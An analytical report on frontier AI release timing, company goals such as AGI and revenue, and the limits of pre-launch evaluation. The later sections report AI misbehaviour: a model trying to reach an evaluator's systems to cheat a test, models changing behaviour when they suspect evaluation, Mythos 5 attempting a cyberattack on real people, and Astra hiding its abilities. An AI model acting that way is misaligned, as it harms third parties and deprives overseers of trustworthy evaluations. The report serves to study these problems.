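OpenAI was soon responding to rivals itself. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematical and scientific reasoning, and developers paid $2.19 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one), against $60 for o1-preview. A week later, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use, lost 17% of its market value (Taboga, 2026, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*). Altman then wrote on X that R1 was impressive, that OpenAI would deliver much better models and that "we will pull up some releases".

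Altman, the head of OpenAI, was saying that a rival had changed his company's release dates, but he named no product, and it is hard to find one that moved. OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January, but it had said in December that it planned to do so around the end of January, and on 17 January, before R1 came out, Altman had said the release was a couple of weeks away. The full o3, which OpenAI had promised for shortly after o3-mini, didn't arrive until April. OpenAI may have brought forward something smaller, or tried to and failed. Altman also had a good reason to promise faster releases whether or not he could deliver them, since investors were wondering what OpenAI's lead was worth.

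R1 probably influenced what US companies released more than when they released it. Three days after R1 came out, Altman announced that free ChatGPT users would get o3-mini. Taboga also counts US laboratories' later open-weight models as part of their response. OpenAI did not release its open-weight models until August 2025, more than six months after R1.

OpenAI's best-documented change to a release date came at the end of 2025. Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November. In a memo to employees on 1 December, Altman declared a "code red", told them to concentrate on improving ChatGPT, and postponed work on advertising and on shopping and health agents. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, less than a month after GPT-5.1.

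Tom Warren reported in The Verge on 5 December, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.2 later in the month but had moved it up, perhaps to 9 December. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said at the launch that the code red had helped with the release but wasn't the reason it came out that week.

These accounts can be reconciled. Gemini 3 came out too late to have prompted OpenAI to develop GPT-5.2, but it could have led the company to cut the last week or two of preparation. Warren's sources deserve some weight because they predicted the unannounced release date to within two days. If they were also right that OpenAI had originally planned a release later in December, the date moved up by at most 20 days, since that was all that remained of the month. The code red also delayed some products so that OpenAI could improve another, so the response to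 Gemini 3 slowed some of the company's work as well as speeding some up.

By the time GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, OpenAI's executives had also called Anthropic's rise a "code red". According to Axios, that alarm led the company to concentrate on business customers. This is good evidence that a rival changed OpenAI's strategy, but not that it changed a release date. The phrase also becomes less informative when executives use it every few months.

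### The launches of 2026

For most of the clusters of releases in 2026, the only evidence the public has is the release dates. The busiest cluster began on Tuesday 1 September, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash and Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 on Wednesday, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on Thursday. In one case, a model overtook another after only five hours, according to 21世纪经济报道's *GPT-6、Gemini、Muse密集迭代，大模型王座不再稳固* (2026).

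OpenAI's plans before that week are partly known. It had been signalling Astra's arrival for half a month, according to 钛媒体's *AGI，真的来了？*, and on 18 August it judged that the model might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It then slowed the release to add safety testing, Axios reported. OpenAI was therefore already planning to release Astra before Anthropic launched anything, and the only documented change to the date was a delay. OpenAI may still have chosen that Thursday over the following Monday because of Anthropic, but no document or statement supports this. Google's and Meta's plans before that week are not known.

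According to 梁's account of a CNBC interview, Altman agreed that all the companies were releasing updates faster and attributed this partly to people returning from their summer holidays. Ahmed Abbasi, a business professor at Notre Dame, told CNBC that developers were trying to keep up with competitors and show customers that they were innovating at least as quickly. Both explanations can be right, since the holidays might explain why the launches came in September and rivalry might explain why no company wanted to wait until October.

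On 22 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna within hours of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Nolan calls this a sign of the companies' heated rivalry, but offers no evidence that either company changed its release date. OpenAI often releases cheaper versions of a flagship model after the flagship, as it did with GPT-5.6, so customers could have expected Sol and Luna that autumn whatever Anthropic did.

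On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model minutes after Anthropic released its own. ForkLog, a news site, reported that both companies had planned to launch at the same time that day, and that Anthropic then moved its launch 15 minutes earlier. That would mean OpenAI's release was not a reply to Anthropic's, though headlines made it look like one. If Anthropic moved its launch to beat OpenAI, this was a launch race in the strict sense, and it shortened testing by 15 minutes.

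Chinese competition became a factor again on 16 July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. According to Taboga, US companies responded with rapid product releases. Anthropic's Opus 5, for instance, came out eight days later. A company could respond that fast if it kept finished models in reserve for the purpose, but Taboga found no public evidence that US laboratories do. If Anthropic had no such reserve, Opus 5 must have been nearly ready when Kimi K3 came out, and the rival release can at most have led Anthropic to skip some final preparation.

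### How often would chance produce a cluster?

It seems unlikely that four leading companies would release models within three days by chance. If each released a model once every 30 days on average, at random and independently of the others, this would happen about once every 20 years. Together, the four would make 4 × 365 ÷ 30, or about 49, releases a year, any of which could be the first in a cluster. The chance that a particular rival releases a model in the next three days is about 3 ÷ 30, or 0.1, so the chance that all three rivals do is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001. The expected number of clusters is therefore 49 × 0.001, or about 0.05 a year.

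That seems to rule out chance, but the result depends heavily on the assumed 30-day gap between releases. Halving the gap doubles the number of releases that could start a cluster and doubles the chance that each of the three rivals joins it, so clusters become 16 times as common.

Counting real releases doesn't settle the matter, because the result depends on what counts as a release. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) lists 29 frontier releases by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. If the list covers the same period as the paper's data on AI use, January 2024 to April 2026, each company released one about every 150 days on average. At that rate, a cluster of four would practically never happen by chance.

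But the September cluster included a minor update of Muse Spark and a model from Flash, Google's smaller, faster line. The same study puts 36 other models on a separate, non-frontier list. If lesser models count towards a cluster, they must also count towards the release rate. Anthropic alone had six launches in 120 days, an average of 24 days apart. The first was Fable 5 on 9 June, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), and the last was Haiku 5.5 on 7 October.

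There is another problem. Nobody picked those four companies in advance. If SpaceXAI, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba had launched in the same three days, journalists would have written much the same story. Eight companies contain 70 different groups of four, so the expected number of clusters is 70 times as high:

| Average gap between one company's releases | Clusters a year, four named companies | Clusters a year, any four of eight |
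|---|---|---|
| 150 days (frontier models, 2024–2026) | 0.0001 | 0.005 |
| 30 days (the worked example) | 0.05 | 3.4 |
| 24 days (Anthropic, June–October 2026) | 0.12 | 8.3 |

The last column overcounts separate episodes, because five companies launching together are counted as five groups of four. It's also unlikely that all eight companies release as often as Anthropic. Still, a cluster like September's could be expected anywhere from almost never to several times a year, depending on choices that a headline writer makes without noticing.

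Chance is enough to explain why Anthropic and OpenAI both launched models on 22 September. Anthropic launched models on 1, 22 and 28 September, and OpenAI on 3, 22 and 29 September, according to the Axios reports and Last Week in AI's *5 new models, 9 misalignment incidents, some Dots* (2026). If each company had picked three of the month's 21 US working days at random, the probability of at least one shared day would have been 39%.

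### Common causes

These calculations assume that companies choose their dates independently unless they are racing. But companies that ignore one another can still launch at about the same time because something else affects them all.

The working week is a small example. The September launches fell on a Tuesday, a Wednesday and a Thursday. If companies launched only on those days, any four launches in the same week would fall within three days of one another. If four companies each launched every 30 days on average, this would happen in about 52 × (7/30)⁴, or 0.15, weeks a year, three times the original figure.

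Holidays could matter more. If each of the four companies put off an August launch and had an even chance of launching in the first week of September instead, all four would launch that week in one year out of 16. New chips can have a similar effect, because companies that receive them at the same time may start and finish their big training runs at about the same time. Businesses that set next year's budgets in the autumn give every supplier a reason to have something new on sale by then. Conferences also fix dates, as when OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol at a developer event on 29 September.

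Governments may have become another common cause of clustered release dates. Euronews' *OpenAI, Meta and xAI unleash flurry of new AI models this week* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 and Muse Spark 1.1 became available on the same Thursday in July 2026, and that xAI released a model the same week. Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure* remarks that the only important question about a new model had lately been whether the Trump administration would let anyone use it. If officials clear several models in one week, several companies will release models that week, even if none of them is responding to a rival.

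### What the release statistics show

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) has the most detailed data on release timing. It dates the arrival of model versions from dozens of developers, using a benchmarking firm's records and traffic on OpenRouter, the marketplace that Fradkin studied. Versions in the top quarter for capability averaged 0.54 arrivals a week, but all of them arrived in just 24% of the weeks.

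The versions are more bunched than chance would explain. If they arrived independently at that rate, 42% of weeks would have at least one (1 − e^(−0.54)). But Zhang and colleagues counted versions, and companies often release several at once, as OpenAI did when it launched Sol and Luna on the same day. Such launches would produce bunching in the data even if no two companies released in the same month.

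They also found that the leader's frontier releases came a median of one week after a rival's. Whether that gap is short enough to suggest a reaction depends on how long it would be by chance. The four flagship models they followed each faced a rival release of comparable or higher capability more than once every two weeks. If such releases arrive at random once every two weeks, the median time since the last one is 1.4 weeks, close to the observed gap. If only versions in the top tenth count, of which there were 11 a year, the median is 3.3 weeks, and a one-week gap looks more like a reaction, though it could also reflect any of the common causes.

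Zhang and colleagues offer an explanation of frequent releases that doesn't require companies to respond to rivals' release dates. Every release has a fixed cost, which includes evaluation, safety work and setting up the servers, so a company saves up improvements until they are worth that cost and releases them together. Several companies doing this on their own schedules will together produce a new model every few weeks. They can't wait long between releases, because a frontier version loses half its share of OpenRouter's revenue within twelve weeks of the initial surge, mostly to newer models from rivals. Competition can therefore force a company to release often without determining the day, or even the month, of each release.

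The sales data also give little support to the idea that a company must respond immediately to a particular rival launch. In the four weeks after a comparable rival release, a version's revenue share fell by about 23% on average. In the rare four-week periods without one nearby, it fell by about 21%. The comparison is rough, since there were only 310 such periods and earlier launches were still drawing customers away. But if a version loses nearly as much share without a new rival release, a company that rushes out a response probably gains more publicity than sales.

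## What the companies say they are racing towards

If a model loses nearly as many sales without a rival launch as with one, sales alone don't explain much of the hurry. The companies name larger goals, such as artificial general intelligence, and critics reply that these are too vague to justify a race. A clear goal would meet four conditions:

1. The company states it in advance.
2. Somebody can measure progress towards it.
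3. It specifies when the race is over.
4. It settles trade-offs, such as whether to finish two more weeks of testing when a rival is about to launch.

People often defend the harm a race causes by pointing to what lies at the end of it, so it matters whether the race has an end, even though an ordinary business such as a bakery doesn't need one. A company might reasonably accept some harm once for a prize that settles everything, but if another launch follows every few weeks, it accepts the harm again each time.

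The goals that companies and their supporters name compare as follows:

| Goal | Stated in advance | Measurable | Has an end | Settles trade-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI, in OpenAI's charter | Yes | Roughly | In principle | In one special case |
| AGI, in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft | Yes, but privately | Mostly | Yes | Only by profit |
| Superintelligence | Yes | No | No agreed one | No |
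| First place on a ranking | Seldom says which ranking | Yes | No | No |
| Users and revenue | Usually | Yes | No | In part |
| Stock-market valuation | Sometimes | Yes | No | In part |
| National advantage | Yes | No | No | No |

### Artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do most of what people can do. OpenAI has used several more exact definitions, which Willison (2026) put in order in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. The company's charter, published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

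The charter doesn't specify whether "most" work means most tasks or most whole jobs. Suppose every job consists of ten tasks, and an AI outperforms people at nine of them. It then outperforms people at 90% of work if we count tasks, but 0% if we count whole jobs.

In its charter, OpenAI promised that if another project with good values and a concern for safety came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. This is a rule for ending a race, and it doesn't cover ordinary launch decisions, such as whether to release a chatbot in March or June.

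OpenAI's contract with Microsoft needed a more exact definition of AGI, because Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved it. The news site The Information revealed in December 2024 that the companies had agreed on a definition in 2023: OpenAI would achieve AGI when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits it owed its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

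The number in this definition measured profit rather than capability. OpenAI could have reached it by selling a mediocre chatbot to enough people, and a much more capable system would not have counted if OpenAI had given it away. The words "able to generate" also left room for a dispute, in which OpenAI would gain from declaring AGI early and Microsoft from denying it. In October 2025 the companies agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration. On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison interprets this as the end of the AGI clause.

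Calling a model AGI therefore had far fewer consequences by the time OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, four months later. Axios reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI, left users to decide for themselves, and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". According to NDTV, OpenAI's official documents did not declare that it had reached AGI. Gizmodo treated the announcement as hype.

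TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* points out that the launch materials left out GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark for economically valuable work. The omission doesn't show that Astra did badly. But OpenAI's charter defines AGI by that kind of work, so if the company were treating that definition as its goal, it would presumably have wanted to show that Astra met it.

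If Brockman is right, OpenAI reached its goal in September 2026, eight years after naming it, and released two more models within three weeks. OpenAI could fairly reply that its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, which takes longer than building it, but that would mean building AGI was never the end of the race.

OpenAI has since added other goals, which TechRadar lists as an automated AI researcher, a faster-growing economy and a personal AGI for everyone on Earth. OpenAI also said it expects AI systems to do a significant portion of its research by March 2028. The date makes the goal more specific, but "significant" could mean 10% or 90%.

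### Superintelligence, first place and national advantage

Superintelligence usually means AI that is far better than the best people at nearly everything. In November 2025 Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, formed a team to pursue what he called "humanist superintelligence", according to Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025). A company memo, Microsoft's *Announcing Copilot leadership update*, describes the mission in more ordinary terms: better test scores, lower costs, models that meet business customers' needs, and research breakthroughs. Managers can measure most of these, but Microsoft could achieve all of them without coming close to superintelligence.

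OpenAI can measure its progress precisely but has no defined end point. It measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so a lower score is better. Parekh puts the score at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 in 2022 and 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra in late 2026, with new abilities, such as useful coding, appearing as it fell. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects more at around 0.68 to 0.70, but nobody can yet say what they will be or how low the score can go. A defender would say that research always involves this kind of uncertainty.

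First place on a ranking is easier to recognise. OpenAI introduced Astra as the most intelligent model in the world, and its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 99% on ARC-AGI-3. Such scores measure ability imperfectly, but they have bigger problems as goals. A company can wait for its results before choosing which rankings to advertise. Once scores approach 100%, there is also almost no room left to improve on that test, and companies move to a harder one.

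A company that wants to be first on a ranking has a reason to release its model as soon as it beats the rival's. For that goal, further testing is worthwhile only if it raises the score, and it delays taking first place. According to Parekh, OpenAI's and Anthropic's best public models were tied at about 174 on Epoch AI's index in late November 2026, so a very small improvement would have put either company in the lead.

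National advantage is the vaguest of these goals. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) quotes a post by President Trump: "Whoever wins AI, WINS!", which is true by definition. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, was more specific in October 2026. He argued that if the United States didn't build data centres, countries like China would take the lead and set the norms (凤凰网, *亚马逊CEO：AI业务年化收入超250亿美元，砸2200亿美元仍无法满足需求*, 2026). That may be a good reason to build data centres, which is part of Amazon's business. But it isn't a reason for OpenAI to launch a model a week before Anthropic, because both companies are American and the country would have both models within a week anyway.

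### The argument against AGI as a guiding goal

The fullest criticism of AGI as a goal comes from Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. They address researchers and don't discuss release dates, but much of their argument applies to companies too. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Researchers should choose goals for their scientific, engineering or social merit.
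2. Six "traps" make it harder to choose goals this way.
3. Talk of AGI makes every one of these traps worse.
4. Researchers can avoid the traps by pursuing many specific goals and giving more people a say in choosing them.
5. Therefore, researchers should stop treating AGI as the goal of the field.

Few people would deny the first premise. The traps in the second are real, and OpenAI's history includes several of them. One is the illusion of consensus, in which people use the same word and wrongly assume that they agree. OpenAI defined AGI publicly in terms of work and privately in terms of profit. Another is the "goal lottery", in which luck or incentives lead people to adopt a goal that has little merit. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give the example of the pursuit of top benchmark scores, which persists because it brings money and prestige.

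"Generality debt" means relying on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. The other traps are doing bad science, because no experiment can refute a claim about something undefined; treating political and ethical choices as purely technical; and excluding the communities and disciplines that a system will affect.

The argument depends mainly on the third premise. Researchers chased benchmark scores and ran sloppy experiments long before AGI became a popular goal, and they might continue to do both if the field dropped the term. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give plausible examples of the pursuit of AGI making these problems worse, but they don't compare researchers who pursue it with researchers who don't.

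Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider the objection that AGI needs a better definition. Other researchers have proposed levels of AGI, similar to the levels of automation for self-driving cars, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that such efforts might avoid some of the traps. They answer that people like AGI as a goal because it unites the whole field, which conflicts with having many goals, and that the term has attracted too much hype for a definition to fix. The Astra launch supports their point about hype, since OpenAI had defined AGI eight years earlier and its president still left the question to users.

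If the field must have a single goal, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings". This isn't much clearer, because nobody could tell when a race towards it was over either.

A second objection is that vague aims have often guided successful research. The founders of DeepMind, now part of Google, set out to "solve intelligence", and the company later produced AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. But AlphaFold's developers also worked towards an exact target, their score in a regular contest to predict unpublished protein structures. The vague aim may have attracted the people and the money. People also easily forget the vague aims that led nowhere.

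The criticism that companies took on generality debt, by building general models without deciding what they were for, has held up less well than the other criticisms. Putting off that decision seems to have worked, at least technically, since Astra can lay out a circuit board, format a legal contract and help to improve a result about gaps between prime numbers.

Unlike most researchers, companies can keep a vague mission for recruitment and speeches while running the business on exact commercial targets.

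### Commercial targets

By Parekh's figures for November 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year and OpenAI's was heading for about $70 billion. Anthropic had committed to buying about $895 billion of computing power, and OpenAI about $750 billion. The payments will be spread over many years, but they total about eleven times each company's annual revenue. A company with such commitments has to keep growing, which gives it a reason to keep launching products whatever its rivals do.

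A company with a revenue target can, in principle, calculate whether more testing is worth a delay. At $70 billion a year, OpenAI takes in about $1.35 billion a week. If a week's delay loses 2% of that week's revenue (a made-up figure), it costs $27 million, and a week of testing is worthwhile if it prevents more than that in expected losses. Managers can use past launches to estimate the cost of the delay, but the losses that testing would prevent are much harder to estimate. Harm to other people counts in this calculation only if it ends up costing the company money.

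Stock-market listings add to the pressure. In September 2026, Mills reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at valuations of several trillion dollars and had to keep offering better models to justify those valuations. Anthropic went public in November in the biggest listing ever and was worth about $1.2 trillion a week later. OpenAI, which investors last valued at $1.25 trillion, plans to list in 2027.

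A share price already reflects the launches that investors expect, so a company has to keep exceeding their expectations to keep raising it, with no final price to reach. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*, Nadella accepted that investors are right to ask what a company did for them this quarter, though he thought managers should also be working on the results ten quarters ahead. Investors will now ask Anthropic the same question every quarter.

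Anthropic's launches suggest that these targets may affect when a model comes out. The company made two launches in the twelve weeks from 9 June 2026, then four in the 37 days from 1 September, shortly before its listing. A wish to impress investors could explain the faster pace, but so could the end of the summer holidays, the launch of Astra and a price war, which all fell in the same weeks. No public document connects any of the four dates with the listing.

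Going public can also slow a company down, because a scandal just before the listing would be expensive. According to Siegler's *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026), when OpenAI and Anthropic held models back in the summer of 2026, cynics suggested they might be trying to control their spending before going public.

The best evidence that a commercial goal changed a launch date is OpenAI's "code red" of December 2025, which may have brought GPT-5.2 forward. Altman put ChatGPT ahead of advertising and shopping, which suggests he cared more about keeping users than about finding new revenue quickly. There is no comparable evidence of a company changing a launch date because it thought AGI was near. Commercial goals don't explain every date, however, since OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because of its safety framework, which is a set of rules about risk rather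 than a goal.

### Companies that say they need not lead

In 2026 the heads of two of the richest technology companies said they didn't need the best model. Microsoft's Satya Nadella wrote in June that the priority should be "a frontier ecosystem, not just a frontier model", as Asianet Newsable's *Nadella* (2026) reported. He told Stratechery that Microsoft is at its worst when it does things "out of envy". In an essay of 6 December, he borrowed the economist George Stigler's 1961 argument that each further search for information brings a smaller return. *Satya Nadella's two frontiers of intelligence essay turns to AI costs* (Constantin, 2026) reports his view that companies should likewise ask "how much intelligence the task is worth".

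Jassy told investors in July that Amazon could have "a wildly successful business" without a frontier model of its own (Gerut, 2026, *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*). Amazon's cloud service Bedrock sells access to many companies' models. In October, he predicted that within two to three years, six to eight models could each handle at least 95% of workloads (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*). He also said that the early leader never ends up as the only choice.

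Siegler is sceptical, arguing that it is easy to be relaxed about the frontier if you aren't at it and own large stakes in the companies that are. Amazon's accounts support his point. In the second quarter of 2026 it recorded $53.4 billion of income mainly from its investment in Anthropic, more than three times the operating profit of its whole cloud business. Amazon can therefore do very well from the race even when another company is ahead. The claim that no single model will dominate also suits Amazon because it sells access to competing models.

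Both companies were still trying to catch up. Suleyman said in April 2026 that "we must deliver the absolute frontier", and aimed to reach it by 2027, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Aims to Create Large Cutting-Edge AI Models By 2027* (2026). In October he told staff that Microsoft had built a better model than OpenAI's flagship, according to Ehsan's *Microsoft's AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI's* (2026). When Stratechery asked Nadella whether he wanted Microsoft's models to compete fully at the frontier one day, he said they already did.

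Peter DeSantis, who runs Amazon's AI work, admitted in June that its models "haven't been at the very frontier" and hoped to be among the leaders within a year (Stan, 2026, *Amazon AI chief admits models lag OpenAI and Anthropic*). Jassy confirmed in July that Amazon was building a frontier model, but he gave costs as the reason, since owning one would make Amazon's own apps cheaper to run and help lower prices for its cloud customers (PYMNTS, *Amazon Puts AI Agents to Work as Sales Top $200 Billion*).

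Amazon's next steps fit Jassy's account fairly well. The company dropped most of its older Nova models, and a new flagship was due at its annual conference, as The Next Web's *Amazon is winding down most of its Nova AI models* reported that summer. At the conference it released Ergo, a model with downloadable weights that it promoted as fast and cheap. In *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet*, Herrera (2026) quotes Mike Gualtieri, an analyst at Forrester, as saying that Ergo "keeps them in the model game, but it doesn't leapfrog anyone". If Ergo was the planned flagship, Amazon released it at the event it had chosen months earlier.

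Whatever Nadella's motives for asking his question, it gives companies a stopping point, which the goals of reaching AGI and being first do not. Once a model does a task well enough, a more capable one adds nothing, and only a cheaper one is worth launching. Companies can also race to be cheapest, as OpenAI and Anthropic showed in September. To tell whether a model is good enough for a task, a company has to know what the model can do.

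## What a company knows about a model's abilities when it launches

When people ask whether a company knows what its model can do, they may be asking any of four questions:

- What can the model do at its best, with good instructions, the right tools and plenty of time?
- How often does it succeed at a task it is able to do?
- What will it do in real use, where requests are vague and conditions change?
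- What could a determined misuser get from it?

A model may be able to complete a task without doing so reliably. Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra, gave the model ten long, multi-stage attack scenarios. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model completed nine of them at least once, but its average success rate was 59%. If a model succeeds at a task 59% of the time and each attempt is independent, it has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts and a 7% chance of succeeding all five times. A misuser may need only one success, while a customer who hands over five jobs usually wants all five done.

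Benchmarks mostly measure what a model can do at its best, though running each task several times also shows how often it succeeds. They are easy to repeat, but their tasks are tidier than real work. Public rankings collect votes from people who compare two models' answers, so they measure which answers people prefer, and those may be wrong. In expert testing, specialists try to get the best performance they can from a model. This is the best guide to peak ability and to misuse, but it covers few tasks. Trials with users come closest to real use, and they can also measure misuse. In an example from the Frontier Model Forum, novices attempt a simulated attack with or without a model's help.

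Trials that measure how much a model helps novices need many participants. Suppose 8 of 20 novices succeed at a task with the model and 4 of 20 succeed without it. A gap at least that large would turn up about 30% of the time even if the model made no difference, so the result is only weak evidence that the model doubles their chances. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise in the success rate from 20% to 40%, testers would need about 80 people in each group, which is hard to arrange in the last weeks before a launch.

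### Contaminated, saturated and broken tests

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Suppose a model could solve 60% of a benchmark's tasks without having seen them, but has memorised the answers to a random quarter of the tasks from its training data. It will score 25% plus 60% of the remaining 75%, or 70%. Removing exact copies of the questions from the training data helps, but may miss a forum thread that discusses them. The safest remedy is to write new questions and replace them before the next model trains on them. Because this is expensive, fresh tests tend to be short.

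A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the top that their scores can't be used to distinguish them. On its launch page for Astra, OpenAI boasted that the model "saturates" three hard benchmarks, but saturation makes the model harder to assess. A good pupil and a professor of mathematics would probably both get perfect scores on a school arithmetic test, so the test wouldn't show how much more the professor knows.

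Saturation matters less when the benchmark measures reliability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in something an agent reads, such as a web page. OpenAI dropped two older tests because recent models had saturated them. On a newer one, the share of attacks that failed rose only from 96.23% to 99.79%, but the share that succeeded fell by a factor of 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%, or about one attack in 480.

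Tests can also be faulty. OpenAI stopped using one test of AI research skills after a review found that some of its problems were impossible to solve under the test conditions, which would have made models look weaker than they were. On 22 September, 19 days after Astra's launch, OpenAI corrected the model's published scores on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, because it had misconfigured the original test. OpenAI presumably didn't know at launch that the scores were wrong.

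Cheating has the opposite effect, since a model that finds a way around a task can get credit for an ability it lacks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes an extreme case in its Frontier AI Trends Report. AISI had misconfigured a cybersecurity test, making it impossible to solve. One model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service in an attempt to reach AISI's testing systems. AISI uses an automated monitor to look for cheating, but treats the counts as minimums because the monitor may miss some attempts.

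### Llama 4 and the public ranking

Public rankings can mislead because a company can tune a model to win votes. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a score that put it second on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between two anonymous answers. The score came from an "experimental" version that Meta had tuned for conversation and did not release. When the site's operators ranked the released version, it came in around thirtieth.

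Singh, Nan and colleagues, in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site in the run-up to Llama 4. Companies with this kind of access could publish only their best result. The site's operators disputed the analysis, and several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which competes with the ranked companies. Even so, choosing the best of many noisy scores exaggerates ability. Suppose all 27 variants are equally good and luck typically moves each one's rating by 10 points (the standard deviation). The highest rating will then be about 20 points too high on average. On the scale used by such rankings, a 20-point lead corresponds to winning 53% of the votes against a rival instead of 50%. That could decide first place in a close contest, but it couldn't explain a fall of almost thirty places, which must have been due mainly to the tuning.

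Meta knew that it had submitted one model and released another, so the ranking misled the public more than it misled Meta. The case is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that companies don't know what their models can do. But a company can fool itself this way if its managers choose the variant with the most votes and then treat its score as a measure of ability.

### Models that recognise a test

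A score is also a poor guide if the model recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behaves differently as a result. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AISI, reports that in the institute's test a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Anthropic tried to measure separately how often awareness of the test changed the model's behaviour, which the 96% figure doesn't measure. It used tools that read a model's internal states, and a second model then judged that awareness had shaped a real choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures and criticises Anthropic for giving little or no indication of the direction or size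 of the changes.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of transcripts, all of them among the 57% that awareness did not shape. If the model would have misbehaved equally often in the other 43% without awareness, the overall rate would have been 1 ÷ 0.57, or about 1.8%. If awareness was the only thing preventing misbehavior in every one of those transcripts, the rate would have been 44%. The 43% figure is not enough to determine which rate is right.

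Models that suspect they are being tested do not always behave better. During an AISI test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a cyberattack on real people who had nothing to do with its task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated replications in which the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation. The paper recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test is weaker evidence, because the suspicion may be the reason for it.

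The main worry when assessing a model's abilities is that it could hide what it can do, as Astra did in OpenAI's adversarial tests. High scores are largely unaffected by this problem, because although a model can deliberately fail a task, it can't pass one that is beyond its ability unless it cheats.

### What a clean test can rule out

If testers run n independent trials and see no failures, the 95% upper limit on the model's true failure rate is roughly 3/n. A model with failure rate p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of passing every trial, and the limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is about e^(−pn), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so pn is about 3 at the limit.

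After 3,000 clean trials, then, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%. If customers give the model 10 million tasks a day, that would be 10,000 failures a day:

| Clean trials | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day in 10 million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 54,000 | 0.0056% | about 560 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 10 |

The true number might be zero, since the limit is only the highest failure rate that the test could plausibly have missed. A single failure in 3,000 trials would raise the limit to about 4.7/n, or almost 16,000 failures a day.

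OpenAI's largest published test of Astra before launch was about the size of the one in the table's third row. It simulated more than 54,000 tasks from inside the company, using its coding agent, Codex. Astra was still flagged for serious misbehaviour, though it received roughly half as many flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. Even for a kind of failure that never occurred, the limit would apply only to tasks like those of OpenAI's own staff. The limit also holds only if the trials are independent, and a hundred rewordings of each of thirty requests are closer to thirty trials than to 3,000.

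OpenAI seems to accept the general point. Six days after the launch, it added a note to Astra's system card that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

Defenders of fast release can also use this calculation to argue that if no test of reasonable length can rule out rare failures, two more weeks of testing won't either. But the same reasoning supports staged release better than release to everybody at once. If 1% of customers got the model first, they would give it 100,000 tasks a day, or 3 million in a month, and far fewer people would be exposed to any failures. The company would still need a way to notice the failures.

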